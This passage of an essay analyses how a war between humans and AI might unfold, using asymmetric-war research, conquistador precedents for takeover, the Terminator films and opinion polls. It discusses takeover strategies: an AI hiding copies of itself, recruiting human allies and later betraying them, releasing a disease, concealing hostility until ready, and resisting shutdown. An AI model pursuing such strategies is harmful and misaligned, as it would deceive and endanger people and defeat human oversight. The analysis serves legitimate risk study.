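The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied wars between very unequal sides in a 2001 article, *How the Weak Win Wars*, and a later book with the same title. He measured a side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He halved the stronger side's figure, since great powers have other commitments, and included a war only if the result was still at least five times the weaker side's figure. The halved figure for the United States and its allies was about 53 times North Vietnam's.

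Arreguín-Toft reports that the strong side won 71.5 per cent of 200 wars between unequal sides from 1800 to 2003. The strong side's advantage shrank over time, and by the late twentieth century it was losing slightly more often than it won. He counted stalemates as defeats for the strong side, which makes the decline look somewhat worse than if he had counted only surrenders.

| Period | Wars won by the strong side | Wars in which the sides used opposite approaches |
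| --- | --- | --- |
| 1800–49 | 88.2% | 5.9% |
| 1850–99 | 79.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–49 | 65.1% | 16.1% |
| 1950–99 | 48.8% | 22.2% |

Arreguín-Toft bases his explanation on the last column. A side using a direct approach tries to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, as when two armies meet in battle. A side using an indirect approach tries to destroy the enemy's will to fight. A weak side can do this with guerrilla warfare, and a strong side by attacking civilians, which he calls barbarism. When both sides used the same approach, the strong side won 76 per cent of the time and the war lasted 2.69 years on average. When they used opposite approaches, the weak side won 63 per cent of the time and the war lasted 4.86 years on average.

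Afghanistan shows the difference between conventional and guerrilla warfare. As Arreguín-Toft noted in *How a superpower can end up losing to the little guys* (2007), the Taliban at first fought the Americans and their local allies conventionally and lost quickly. They then turned to guerrilla warfare and retook Kabul in 2021, almost twenty years after losing it.

The mismatch of strategies explains individual wars better than it explains the long decline in the strong side's success. Opposite approaches became about 16 percentage points more common between the first period and the last. Given the win rates above, that should have reduced the strong side's success rate by about six points, but the rate fell by 39, so something else must have changed too. Arreguín-Toft considers other explanations, including the spread of modern weapons and of nationalism. Which of them is right matters here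 because humans would probably resist rule by machines at least as stubbornly as rule by foreigners, but could not count on anyone selling them modern weapons.

It is also unclear which side would be weaker. If open conflict began early, an AI would have almost no soldiers and therefore little power by Arreguín-Toft's measure. It might fight like a guerrilla, hiding copies of itself on ordinary computers, avoiding battles and relying on human sympathisers. Governments, like the Americans in Vietnam, would then be unable to hit the enemy without wrecking the places where it hid. After a long build-up like the one in AI 2027, humans would be the weaker side. The record of weak sides winning should therefore encourage humans only if war comes late, and worry them if it comes early.

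### Could people fight machines as guerrillas?

According to Arreguín-Toft, guerrillas need a sanctuary and a population that supports them. A sanctuary can be rough terrain, or a border region where the enemy is weak or the neighbours are friendly. In the Murid War, which began in 1830, the peoples of the Caucasus held off the Russian empire for almost thirty years from mountain fortresses and the beech forests of Chechnya. The Russians won after they cut down much of the forest and brought in heavy artillery.

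Machines with heat-sensing cameras might not need to cut down the trees to find people. They would still have to search a great deal of land, and an AI might decide that most of it was not worth the effort. People could then survive in the mountains without getting any closer to winning. They would also have a harder time finding a friendly border to cross if the AI were attacking every country.

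Losing outside help might matter less than it seems. Arreguín-Toft found that weak sides with no outside support were still three times as likely to win when the two sides used opposite approaches as when they used the same one. But those fighters could usually capture weapons they knew how to use. A captured drone that accepted commands only from its owner's software would be of little use, and guerrillas who wanted radios or explosives would have to make them without modern industry.

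Local support gives the weaker side food, information and recruits. Villagers can hide a fighter from a foreign patrol that doesn't speak their language, but hiding one from an AI that understood every phone call and recognised every face would be much harder. Of the weaker side's advantages, local support would probably weaken the most, at least in places with cameras and networks.

Many weak sides have also relied on the enemy giving up. The political scientist Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that big countries lose small wars because they have less at stake, so their public or elite eventually tires of the losses. Arreguín-Toft thinks this happens mainly when victory takes longer than people expected. In his account, American forces had defeated North Vietnam militarily by 1969, but its leaders were prepared to wait for American opinion to turn. The United States withdrew in 1973.

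An AI would face no pressure from voters or grieving parents to end a war. It might still stop short of a mountain range if taking it would use up robots it needed elsewhere. But unlike a superpower that gives up a distant war and goes home, it would still control the plains, the ports and the power stations.

Guerrillas also depend on the enemy's restraint, because their families and farms remain within its reach. When the British captured one of the Boer capitals in southern Africa in 1900, the surviving Boer commanders were closely divided over whether to go on fighting. They chose to continue because they trusted the British to behave decently. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children then died in British concentration camps. Arreguín-Toft concludes that guerrilla warfare can bring losses too great to bear when the enemy shows no restraint or wants to destroy the population.

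Brutality can backfire. French troops used torture to win the Battle of Algiers in 1957, but the torture turned people in France against the war and strengthened Algerian resistance. Within a few years France had given up Algeria. An AI would also anger the people it ruled, but it would have no public at home to protest against the war.

### Five hundred men in Mexico

Years before AI 2027, Kokotajlo looked for opposing precedents in conquests by very small forces. His essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* challenges the assumption that an AI would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. He says at the outset that he isn't a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

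Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in the spring of 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its island capital, Tenochtitlán. On the way to the capital, Cortés fought some of the peoples he met and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor let Cortés into the city as a guest. Cortés then took him hostage and tried to govern through him.

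The plan then nearly collapsed. The Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him because his expedition was illegal. Cortés left some of his men in the capital, defeated the governor's force on the coast and added the survivors to his army. When he returned, the city was rising against the Spaniards, and in the summer of 1520 they had to fight their way out at night with heavy losses.

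Cortés and his men took refuge in Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs, and built a much larger alliance. By May 1521 he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. Tenochtitlán surrendered on 13 August after what Origins' *The Fall of Tenochtitlan* describes as a brutal 75-day siege. About two years and four months had passed since the landing.

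Kokotajlo thinks that better weapons helped but were not enough. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Spanish equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the Spaniards also had more experience invading unfamiliar countries, which made them better at judging whom to recruit and which promises they could break. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from 2020, he describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings in allies for the next battle. An AI that could do this would not need a miracle weapon, or an army of its own at the start.

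Kokotajlo's other examples are similar. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic, and captured the emperor at their first meeting. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, yet between 1506 and 1513 he seized key ports around the Indian Ocean from states that sometimes had more cannons than he did. Epidemics played no part in Albuquerque's success, and Kokotajlo uses this as his main answer to readers who attribute the conquests to disease.

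In Mexico, smallpox broke out after Cortés had fled the capital. It killed people on both sides, but it weakened the city shortly before it was besieged. Kokotajlo believes the disease mattered mostly because it spread chaos that the Spaniards could exploit. An AI that released a disease might aim for the same effect.

### Whose victory was it?

The historian Matthew Restall objects to calling the fall of Tenochtitlán a Spanish achievement. In *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021), on Oxford University Press's blog, he points out that less than 1 per cent of the besiegers were Spaniards. Most were Nahuas, like the Aztecs themselves, and many had been subjects of the empire. Spanish veterans later exaggerated their part in self-promoting accounts.

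The allies also made their own decisions. In late June 1521, after the defenders captured 68 Spaniards and executed them on top of the main temple, tens of thousands of Cortés's allies went home. The allies returned in July, when the city was weakening. If they had stayed away, Cortés might have failed to take it.

*Myths of military revolution* argues more broadly against explaining early European expansion by superior weapons and tactics. It argues that the innovations that transformed war within Europe were missing from the expeditions overseas, and that Europeans succeeded by winning local support and, above all, by deferring to powerful states they could not beat. In 1521, the year Tenochtitlán fell, a Chinese fleet drove Portuguese ships away from the coast near Guangzhou. Kokotajlo argues that he did not cherry-pick his cases, since three such conquerors came from one small region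 within a few decades. But a list of conquests still leaves out the places that the same people did not try to conquer because they expected to fail.

These objections weaken the picture of a few brilliant invaders more than they weaken Kokotajlo's argument about AI, which already gives local allies a central role. But they do make his argument depend on the AI finding such allies. Cortés could not have taken the city without the help of many people who preferred him to the Aztecs. An AI without robots would likewise need many human helpers, who might think they were using it against their own enemies. If governments could keep their populations and each other from accepting the AI's help, it could not take over this way, though the rivalries in AI 2027 suggest that this might be hard.

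The conquest was also slower than the usual story implies. Restall notes that campaigns in and around the former empire continued for another 26 years, and he prefers to date the conquest from 1517 to 1547. Pizarro seized an emperor in an afternoon, but the Spaniards did not complete their control of the region until 1572. The decisive moments were quick, and although later rebels prolonged the fighting, they did not restore either empire.

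### Expecting a short war

In 1866, Prussia defeated Austria in less than two months, after one major battle. In August 1914, German planners hoped to beat France in about six weeks, and many soldiers on both sides thought they would be home by Christmas. The war lasted more than four years. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its leaders expected a quick victory and many Western officials feared that Kyiv would fall within days, but the two armies were still fighting more than three years later.

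Strong countries may be especially prone to this mistake. Arreguín-Toft argues that a side with an overwhelming advantage expects to win quickly and overwhelmingly, and Slantchev's results support the idea that stronger attackers are slower to change their minds once the war begins. An AI with only roughly human judgement could easily repeat the mistake of 1914.

Some wars end sooner than people expect. France prepared for a long war in 1939 but collapsed within six weeks of the German attack in May 1940. A prediction that people would have years to organise against machines could be wrong in the same way.

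### An enemy that isn't human

Some of the reasons human wars drag on have little to do with human nature and would also apply to an AI. Any attacker has to move supplies, hold what it captures and act on incomplete information. Divided defenders would also be easier for an AI to beat than united ones, as they are for human attackers.

Other patterns depend on both sides being human. Most wars end when leaders decide to stop, long before either side runs out of people to fight, and a losing government can usually expect its people to survive. Human armies tire, desert and mutiny. A country that loses its young men needs about twenty years to raise more, whereas a factory could replace a robot in days. If the machines had such factories, these differences would mostly favour them in a long war.

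Until its robots could do everything its human helpers did, an AI would need people, and its position would be closer to that of Cortés in 1520, who had a few hundred soldiers and relied on allies to whom he had made many promises. After the victory, the Spaniards broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region. An AI that no longer needed its human helpers would have even less reason to keep its word.

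## The war in The Terminator compared with the analyses

The war in James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), is the best-known fictional war with machines. It lasts about 32 years and ends in a human victory. Both films are mostly chases around Los Angeles before the war starts, so the audience learns about the fighting only from a few short battle scenes and from what visitors from the future remember.

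### What happens in the war

In the first film, a soldier, Kyle Reese, arrives from 2029 to protect a waitress, Sarah Connor, from a Terminator, a killing machine disguised as a man. Reese tells her that a nuclear war will come in "a few years", and that nobody knew at first who had started it. Reese, as quoted in Filmsite's *The Terminator (1984)*, blames a network of defence computers called Skynet, which saw all people as a threat and "decided our fate in a microsecond". Patrol machines from automated factories then hunted the survivors or rounded them up into camps. Sarah's future son, John, organised a resistance. By 2029 it had smashed Skynet's defence grid, and Skynet sent the Terminator back to kill Sarah before John was born.

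The familiar explanation that Skynet attacked because its operators tried to switch it off comes only from the second film, as do the exact dates. The journalist Matthew Yglesias quotes the film's dialogue in *The case for Terminator analogies*, published in Slow Boring. The United States removes human decisions from strategic defence, and Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997. It becomes self-aware at 2.14 a.m. on 29 August, and its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet fires missiles at Russia because it knows that the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies in America. In the screenplay's opening narration, which Rhizome reproduces, three billion people die that day.

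By 2029, the machines' war against the survivors "had raged for decades", according to the first film's title card, which Dirks transcribes in *Greatest Film Scenes*. In Filmsite's summary, Reese served from 2021 to 2029, and only the last two years were under John Connor.

The war is different in *Terminator* (Cameron, 1982), an earlier prose outline for the screenplay. There, the tide turns in 2026, and the computer controls germs and chemicals as well as nuclear weapons. It attacks because it has decided that humans are obsolete and wants to create "real order" in their place. The outline's date also shows that President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, can't have inspired the basic plot, because Reagan announced it in March 1983, eight months later. Bangor University's *The Terminator at 40* (2024) and EBSCO's *The Terminator (film)* both connect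 the film with that plan.

### Point by point

| | The first two films | The main analyses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motive | Skynet sees people as a threat; in the second film, they are trying to switch it off | The AI wants resources, or safety from being switched off |
| Warning | The operators are alarmed at once; the public hears nothing | Often years of preparation, with signs that people miss or ignore |
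| Weapons | Nuclear missiles, then armed machines | Often an engineered disease; also hacking, persuasion and new inventions |
| Robots | They hunt people and infiltrate their shelters | They mostly replace human workers; in AI 2027, drones also kill survivors |
| Open conflict | About 32 years | Seconds to days if the AI waits until it is ready; perhaps years if it doesn't |
| Human unity | One resistance, eventually under one leader | Rival countries and companies that may not know who is attacking |
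| Winner | Humans | Usually the machines, though sceptics think humans would be hard to beat |

The films match the analyses most closely on motive. In Saklakov's model, an AI that people might shut down should attack if it can seize control without losing too much, and Skynet does this. The second film also resembles the bargaining model's account of a preventive war. The operators see Skynet's power growing too fast to control and try to stop it while they can, but Skynet strikes before they succeed, and neither side offers a deal.

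The films differ most from the analyses over timing. Skynet has 25 days between going online and attacking, and nothing in the dialogue suggests that it spends them plotting. The AI Yudkowsky describes would have behaved perfectly during that time and alarmed no one until it could win. Skynet has what Sotala calls a major strategic advantage, enough to cause a catastrophe but not to rule. The films therefore give a fair picture of what might follow if people discovered a dangerous AI early and it fought back with whatever it had, but a poor picture of a war started by an AI that had chosen when to attack.

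Skynet's use of nuclear missiles also helps the humans. About 5.9 billion people were alive in 1997, so if three billion died on the first day, about 2.9 billion were left, although hunger and radiation would have killed many more. RAND's researchers likewise concluded that even an AI that launched every warhead would probably leave survivors. The missiles would also have wrecked the power grid that Skynet ran on. The films give it automated factories that can build tanks and robots, but don't explain who mined the ore or repaired the turbines. If AI Impacts is right about how much machines depend on people, a real Skynet might have run out of electricity early in the war.

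A war of 32 years would be more than three times as long as the main phase of the Vietnam War, the longest in the Correlates of War data. The Murid War lasted almost thirty years, but the weaker side lost.

The films are more pessimistic about human unity than they first appear. In the second film, the Russians are friendly with America, but they do most of Skynet's killing for it because they think America has attacked them. RAND's players feared making the same mistake when they had to decide whether China was behind a cyberattack. The survivors in the first film didn't know who had started the war, so even the nuclear exchange doesn't count as an unmistakable attack by a machine. People unite only after their governments have gone. They then have an advantage that Cortés's opponents lacked, because no human faction in either film sides with the machines.

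Science Focus asked Paul Scharre, a researcher on military AI at the Center for a New American Security, whether people would really win. Scharre laughed and asked whether chimpanzees could win a war against humans. But chimpanzees never had factories and weapons for humans to seize, so the comparison fits an AI that has already been through a long build-up better than one that is 25 days old.

### What makes the war long and winnable

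Skynet attacks openly and kills only about half of humanity. Once its patrol machines arrive, the survivors know who the enemy is and that they will be exterminated, so they have no reason to surrender.

The machines then give the humans time to organise. In Cameron's outline, the resistance meets in an underground car park, with dogs at the entrance that can smell a disguised machine. Skynet sends many of its prisoners to camps instead of killing them immediately, and one of Connor's squads frees Reese from a camp while he is still young enough to train. Keeping prisoners together in badly guarded camps gives the resistance a source of recruits. The fighters also have energy rifles, along with shotguns and sharp sticks. In a real war with machines, guerrillas would probably not get advanced weapons that worked for them.

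The resistance can also win by destroying a single system. Reese says "We'd won" because the defence grid has fallen, and Skynet has no other base to fight from. A program that had copied itself to thousands of computers would not be defeated by the loss of one building. *Terminator 3* (2003) evidently addresses this problem, as its heroes go looking for Skynet's central computer and learn that it doesn't have one.

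Strangely, Skynet's intelligence grows very fast, yet it fails for three decades to outwit survivors so short of food that they eat rats. In the second film it learns "at a geometric rate", though the dialogue gives no figure. If its abilities doubled every day, they would have grown about 33 million times by 29 August, a faster takeoff than the nine months in AI 2027. The pseudonymous writer skluug notes in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that the machines never do anything especially clever, such as inventing a technology that outclasses everything humans have. One could object that they do invent a time machine, but Skynet uses it only after losing the war.

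### Why the story needs a close fight

According to skluug, there would be no film if the humans didn't stand a chance. The SF Encyclopedia entry on *Terminator 2* makes a similar complaint about the chase, saying that the most efficient killing machine ever built is incompetent at killing because the film needs an upbeat ending for commercial reasons.

The plot of the first film also depends on a human victory. Skynet sends an assassin to 1984 only because it has been beaten in 2029, when killing John Connor would no longer make a difference. The outcome of the war is therefore no evidence of what Cameron or anyone else thought a real war with machines would be like.

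In *Terminator vs. Terminator* (1995), Paul Brians, a scholar of fiction about nuclear war, calls the war in the first film a barely sketched excuse for exciting action and compares the film to a car chase combined with a shooting gallery. He also objects to its fatalism, because nobody in it suggests that the nuclear war might be preventable, and the only sensible response is to learn to fight in the ruins. In the second film, the heroes set out to prevent the war. Brians still finds the film naive, because they do so by destroying one company's research, as if nobody else could repeat it.

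Brians suspects that Cameron borrowed his premise from *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), which begins in almost the same way but has no war. The United States gives Colossus, a computer sealed inside a mountain, control of its nuclear missiles. Colossus joins forces with a Soviet counterpart, and when people cut the link between them, the machines fire missiles until people restore it. Technicians secretly try to disarm the warheads, but Colossus is watching and detonates some in their silos. By the end it rules the world. Skynet and Colossus start with the same weapons, but Colossus uses them mainly as a threat, so it keeps its power supply and billions of people to work for it.

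In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave us the word "robot", the machines win. They are artificial workers made of something like flesh, and people have let them take over nearly all labour and given them weapons to fight human wars. The robots revolt and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. But the robots are wearing out and can't reproduce. The humans have burned the instructions for making more of them, and the last man doesn't know how. AI Impacts raised the same problem a century later, that machines might win a war and then be unable to survive. The play ends with a hint that two of the robots may found a new race.

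*Colossus* and *R.U.R.* both hold an audience without an even contest. The suspense in *Colossus* comes from the attempts to deceive the machine, and much of the interest in *R.U.R.* is in what the winners do next. Action films in particular need the two sides to be well matched, and they are the kind of story most people have seen.

### Does the film get the danger right?

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that such stories confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Intelligence is a means of reaching goals, not a source of them. The two often go together in people because our ancestors were violent primates, among whom clever individuals could gain status and have more offspring. If we had evolved from orangutans or elephants, Zador and LeCun suggest, we might not expect intelligence and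 a drive to dominate to go together at all. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so they need not have even a survival instinct, and people can give them whatever goals they like.

This would be a good criticism of Cameron's 1982 outline, in which the computer wants to replace humanity with something better, but it fits the finished films less well. In those, Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat, or because they are about to switch it off. skluug points out that other critics make a related mistake, seeing hatred that is in neither film. The journalist Kelsey Piper has dismissed stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity", and the writer Sam Harris has described the Terminator scenario as one of spontaneous malice.

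An AI could protect itself without the instinct for self-defence that Zador and LeCun deny it would have, just as a chess program protects its queen without fearing its loss. As Yglesias says of Skynet, it can't achieve its goals if it is dead. This reasoning applies to almost any goal that takes time to reach, but much less to a system whose only goal is to finish its current task. Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence doesn't force an AI to have goals beyond that.

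The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no apparent wish to dominate anyone, which fits Zador and LeCun's view. They were still harmful, which gives the other side some support.

Yglesias and skluug go further and recommend the film as an introduction to the subject. In skluug's summary, the case for worrying about AI has two steps, both of which are in *The Terminator*: people may build something more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. Yglesias stresses that the important event is Skynet starting a nuclear war, which happens offscreen, and not the android with the shotgun. He also thinks the series is right about politics. Sarah Connor blows up the laboratory in the second film, but in the third this has only delayed Skynet, because armed forces that fear their rivals will not stop developing such systems.

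Scharre partly supports this last point. He told Science Focus that armed forces will feel compelled to hand more and more decisions to AI, since any side that holds back could be at a huge disadvantage. However, governments have so far refused to give AI control of nuclear weapons, as the government in the film did. Scharre noted that American policy keeps humans involved in any decision to use them, and worried that Russia and China had not made a similar commitment. In November 2024, after he spoke, the American and Chinese presidents jointly affirmed that humans should control that decision.

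Paul Christiano has said that one of his scenarios for an AI disaster "really is more like Terminator". In it, AIs seek influence until a breakdown lets them take over. It was the second of two Christiano scenarios that the journalist Dylan Matthews used in a Vox article to argue that an AI disaster would be creepier than *The Terminator* and would not look like it. Matthews took "influence" to mean persuading people. Christiano later explained, in the same comment, which skluug quotes, that control of the military was a central example of what he meant.

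All of this concerns why a war might start. Yglesias and skluug do not claim that the film shows how such a war would be fought, and skluug suggests that the real danger is better described as "worse than Terminator". The films are also no guide to a gradual loss of control, in which no machine attacks and there is no human resistance for someone like John Connor to lead.

In *Domination*, the lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick objects to the idea of a robot army itself. He describes a "Skynet fallacy": film-makers choose what is interesting to watch, so what they show is unlikely to happen. He argues that an AI with limited resources would not use them to build humanoid soldiers when other methods required less. The method requiring the fewest resources might be to use people, who are plentiful and already manipulated for profit through the internet. Butterick expects that an AI that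 depended on humans would show no outward signs for a long time and would keep them content with gifts, since open hostility would provoke resistance. He finds HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, more believable than Skynet because HAL has no body and knows that it needs the astronauts to trust it.

Cameron anticipated part of this, since most of Skynet's forces are not humanoid. In his outline, flying machines and two-storey vehicles on tank tracks do the ordinary hunting, while Terminators are used for infiltration. Reese calls the one chasing Sarah "an infiltration unit" in a line quoted in Shmoop's *Key quotes from The Terminator*, and a machine needs to look human to walk into a human shelter. Humanoid robots also have an economic use that the films ignore. A machine with hands could work in factories and power stations designed for people, and an AI would need workers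 like that far more than it needed another soldier.

Butterick's point about trust is harder to answer. Before the war, people trusted Skynet "to run it all", and it could have reached any of them through a screen. It has to build machines that pass for people only because it lost that trust by going to war. Butterick's patient AI would never need to build them, but it would need time, and in the second film Skynet's operators are already trying to shut it down.

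## What films do to public and official expectations

Butterick's "Skynet fallacy" matters mainly if the film's picture of war shapes what viewers believe about real AI. People worry about three different effects. Some think such films make people afraid of AI. Others think the films make people expect the wrong kind of danger, such as an army of metal skeletons when the real threat would be a quiet build-up. Others complain that the films make people dismiss a real danger as fiction.

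A film could frighten one viewer and amuse another, so all three effects might exist at once, but each needs its own evidence. For example, someone who fears AI may have a very accurate idea of the danger, and someone who laughs at Skynet may still worry about engineered diseases.

### Fear

Most of the direct tests concern autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a treaty against these weapons call them "killer robots", and opponents have accused the campaigners of using the phrase to scare the public. The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested this accusation soon after the campaign began and reported the result on the blog Duck of Minerva. A YouGov poll asked 1,000 Americans about letting machines choose targets. Half read about "lethal robots" and "killer robots", and the other half read drier phrases such as "autonomous weapons".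 The wording made almost no difference, with most people opposing the weapons under either name. Nearly 40 per cent strongly opposed them.

Carpenter and a colleague, Kevin Young, then looked at films themselves in a 2018 experiment, which they describe in Good Authority. A representative sample of 1,000 Americans said which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots. Half answered this before giving their views on autonomous weapons and half answered it afterwards, so only the first half had just been reminded of films. Young and Carpenter also varied the "killer robots" wording again. Neither the reminder nor the wording had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

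People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and the difference was larger among those who answered the film questions first. Young and Carpenter call this effect strong but give no figure for it in their summary, and they found it only among the most devoted fans.

The link between watching science fiction and opposing the weapons is only a correlation. Films may have changed the fans' minds, or people who already distrusted technology may have enjoyed films that matched their views. The reminder's effect is better evidence of causation, because the researchers decided who got the reminder. But the effect appeared only in one small group, not in the whole sample, so it is more likely to be a fluke.

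The experiment doesn't rule out a general effect either. With 500 people in each half, a difference of up to about six percentage points on a yes-or-no question could be chance, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Asking people about films they saw years ago is also a very mild treatment. Most American adults already know some version of the killer-robot story, and researchers can't compare them with similar Americans who grew up without it.

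Menacing pictures have not had much more effect. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) showed some of their 1,936 American participants Skynet's logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. Others saw home assistants, friendly-looking robots or no picture. The researchers also gave participants a hopeful sentence about AI, a warning that it "could spell the end of humanity", both or neither. Participants then rated their support for AI from 0 to 4.

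Pictures of the film villains had no clear effect by themselves, but pictures and text together had a small one. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the villains and read the warning, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the home assistants and read the hopeful sentence. This is the widest gap among the sixteen groups, and part of it comes from the text. Everyone who read the warning averaged 2.41, so adding the villains seems to have lowered support by about a quarter of a point. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people unfamiliar with AI may not know what to conclude from a picture without matching text. A photograph of a Terminator might therefore make an alarming article slightly more alarming, but the experiment measured only immediate reactions.

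Films also don't explain recent changes in opinion well. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 per cent of American liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By 2026, the figure had risen to 61 per cent among liberals but was 44 per cent among conservatives. Both groups had been able to watch *The Terminator* for almost forty years by 2023, so the film can't by itself explain why only liberals became more worried. News and party politics are more likely reasons.

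### What people picture

*Scary Robots*, a 2019 paper by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, reports a survey of 1,078 people in the United Kingdom about what they thought AI was and what it might do. Of the 622 who described AI in their own words, 42 per cent mentioned computers doing something like thinking or learning, and 25 per cent mentioned robots. Cave and others had pointed out in 2018 that films and books often give AI a body. The three researchers behind the survey worry that this could lead people to think about "gun-toting killer robots" and overlook problems such as biased algorithms.

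Whether the respondents got their image of robots from films is less clear. Only 14 mentioned fiction, and two named *The Terminator*, compared with six who named Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*. People can absorb an image from a film without mentioning it, but Cave and colleagues rightly say that these numbers are too small to support a conclusion.

The survey also used an earlier scheme by Cave and Dihal, which sorts English-language stories about intelligent machines into four hopes, each paired with a fear. The percentages below are for the fears.

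| Hope | Paired fear | Had heard of the fear | Were concerned | Thought it likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Living forever | Becoming more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |
| An easier life | Relying on machines too much and no longer needing people | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| A perfect friend | Preferring AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Stronger armed forces | Computers becoming more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |

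Cave and colleagues call the fear in the last row "Uprising", and almost twice as many people thought it likely as thought it unlikely. But respondents saw only the statement that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us", not the name. That statement could describe Skynet, Yudkowsky and Soares's superintelligence or a gradual loss of control in which nobody fights. People who thought it likely may not have expected a war, let alone one lasting 32 years.

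About 62 per cent of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and some said that technology would advance whatever anyone did. That resembles the fatalism Brians disliked in the first *Terminator* film. When respondents explained their answers, though, they talked about companies, governments, their age and their lack of expertise.

A more recent American poll, conducted by YouGov for Yahoo News in October 2025, asked 1,770 adults directly about catastrophe. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that 53 per cent thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63 per cent thought it was somewhat or very likely to become so advanced that humans could no longer control it. According to Android Central, 61 per cent in the same poll thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence.

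Since 53 and 61 add up to 114, at least 14 per cent of respondents must have thought it likely both that AI would destroy humanity and that it would never become cleverer than people. These beliefs are compatible, because a machine less clever than people could still kill a great many of them if it controlled nuclear missiles. But those respondents were presumably not picturing the superhuman strategist that Bostrom describes. Some may have answered "likely" to every statement.

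The results also depend heavily on the question. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters thought extinction because of AI was likely. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of September, 73 per cent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. These figures don't conflict, because people can be concerned about something they consider unlikely. The Hugging Face break-in, which became public after the first poll, may also have affected the results. Americans in the Quinnipiac poll were much more worried about people using AI to harm others, which would be a conflict between humans.

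Questions about causes of extinction have a different problem, which is that an AI could use one of the other listed causes as its weapon. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 American adults could choose up to three likely causes. Nuclear war was chosen by 55 per cent, climate change by 34 and a pandemic by 26. Skynet attacks with nuclear missiles, and the AI in AI 2027 uses a disease, so a respondent who expected either story to come true could have chosen the weapon, the AI or both.

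Pollsters do not seem to have asked how long a war with machines would last or whether humans would win it. The closest finding is the 63 per cent who expected humans to lose control, but losing control isn't the same as losing a war, and the question had no time limit. So there is no good evidence that people who have seen *The Terminator* expect a longer or more winnable war than people who haven't. Researchers could test this by showing the film's battle scenes to a random half of a sample and asking everyone how long such a war would last and who would win.

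News readers are getting a different picture from the one in *The Terminator*. In September 2026, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning about the technology. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published afterward, described biological and chemical weapons, attacks on infrastructure, and AI that copies itself and resists being switched off, but did not mention robot armies.

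### Dismissing the danger as fiction

Some opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons have used films to make the campaign look silly. In another post on Duck of Minerva, Carpenter recalls accusations of "Hollywood paranoia" and a technology journalist's question about "hysteria over the robopocalypse". Nils Melzer of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy opened a conference slideshow with an image from *Terminator 2*. Zador and LeCun did something similar with the title of their article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, although they also gave reasons for their view.

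Showing that this tactic works is much harder. Carpenter's wording test is relevant because a comic-book phrase might have made people take the weapons less seriously. When a reader of the blog raised that possibility, Carpenter replied that the test was meant to detect an effect in either direction and had found little of either. But the test concerned weapons that governments would own, and a warning that AI might take over the world could be easier to laugh off.

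People who give such warnings often expect readers to laugh. Around 2017, Patrick Sullivan, a lieutenant colonel in the US Army, wrote an essay in War Room urging the United States to make the threat from AI a permanent part of its military strategy. Sullivan began with the "robot apocalypse" of science fiction and took its popularity as a sign that people recognise a real danger. That is weak evidence, since stories about vampires are popular too. Sullivan then warned that readers might dismiss the threat because nobody had ever faced such a machine, and conceded that it might sound like "ridiculous speculation". The essay shows how a writer can use science fiction films to get attention but then have to persuade readers that the subject is serious.

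Polls do show people setting the danger aside. In the survey that Jain describes, 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Among voters who thought extinction was likely, more than nine in ten did not name AI. Those who thought extinction likely but left AI out made up a quarter of all voters. Another YouGov survey found that 41 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, while 84 per cent were concerned about its effect on misinformation.

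Films might contribute to this, but other explanations are simpler. Voters may think that extinction is far off, that politicians can't prevent it, or that this month's rent is more urgent. Or they may not have thought much about the question before a pollster asked it.

Most Americans believe AI could destroy humanity, according to a Politico poll covered in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies, though people could want those for many reasons besides fear of extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

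### "Skynet Day"

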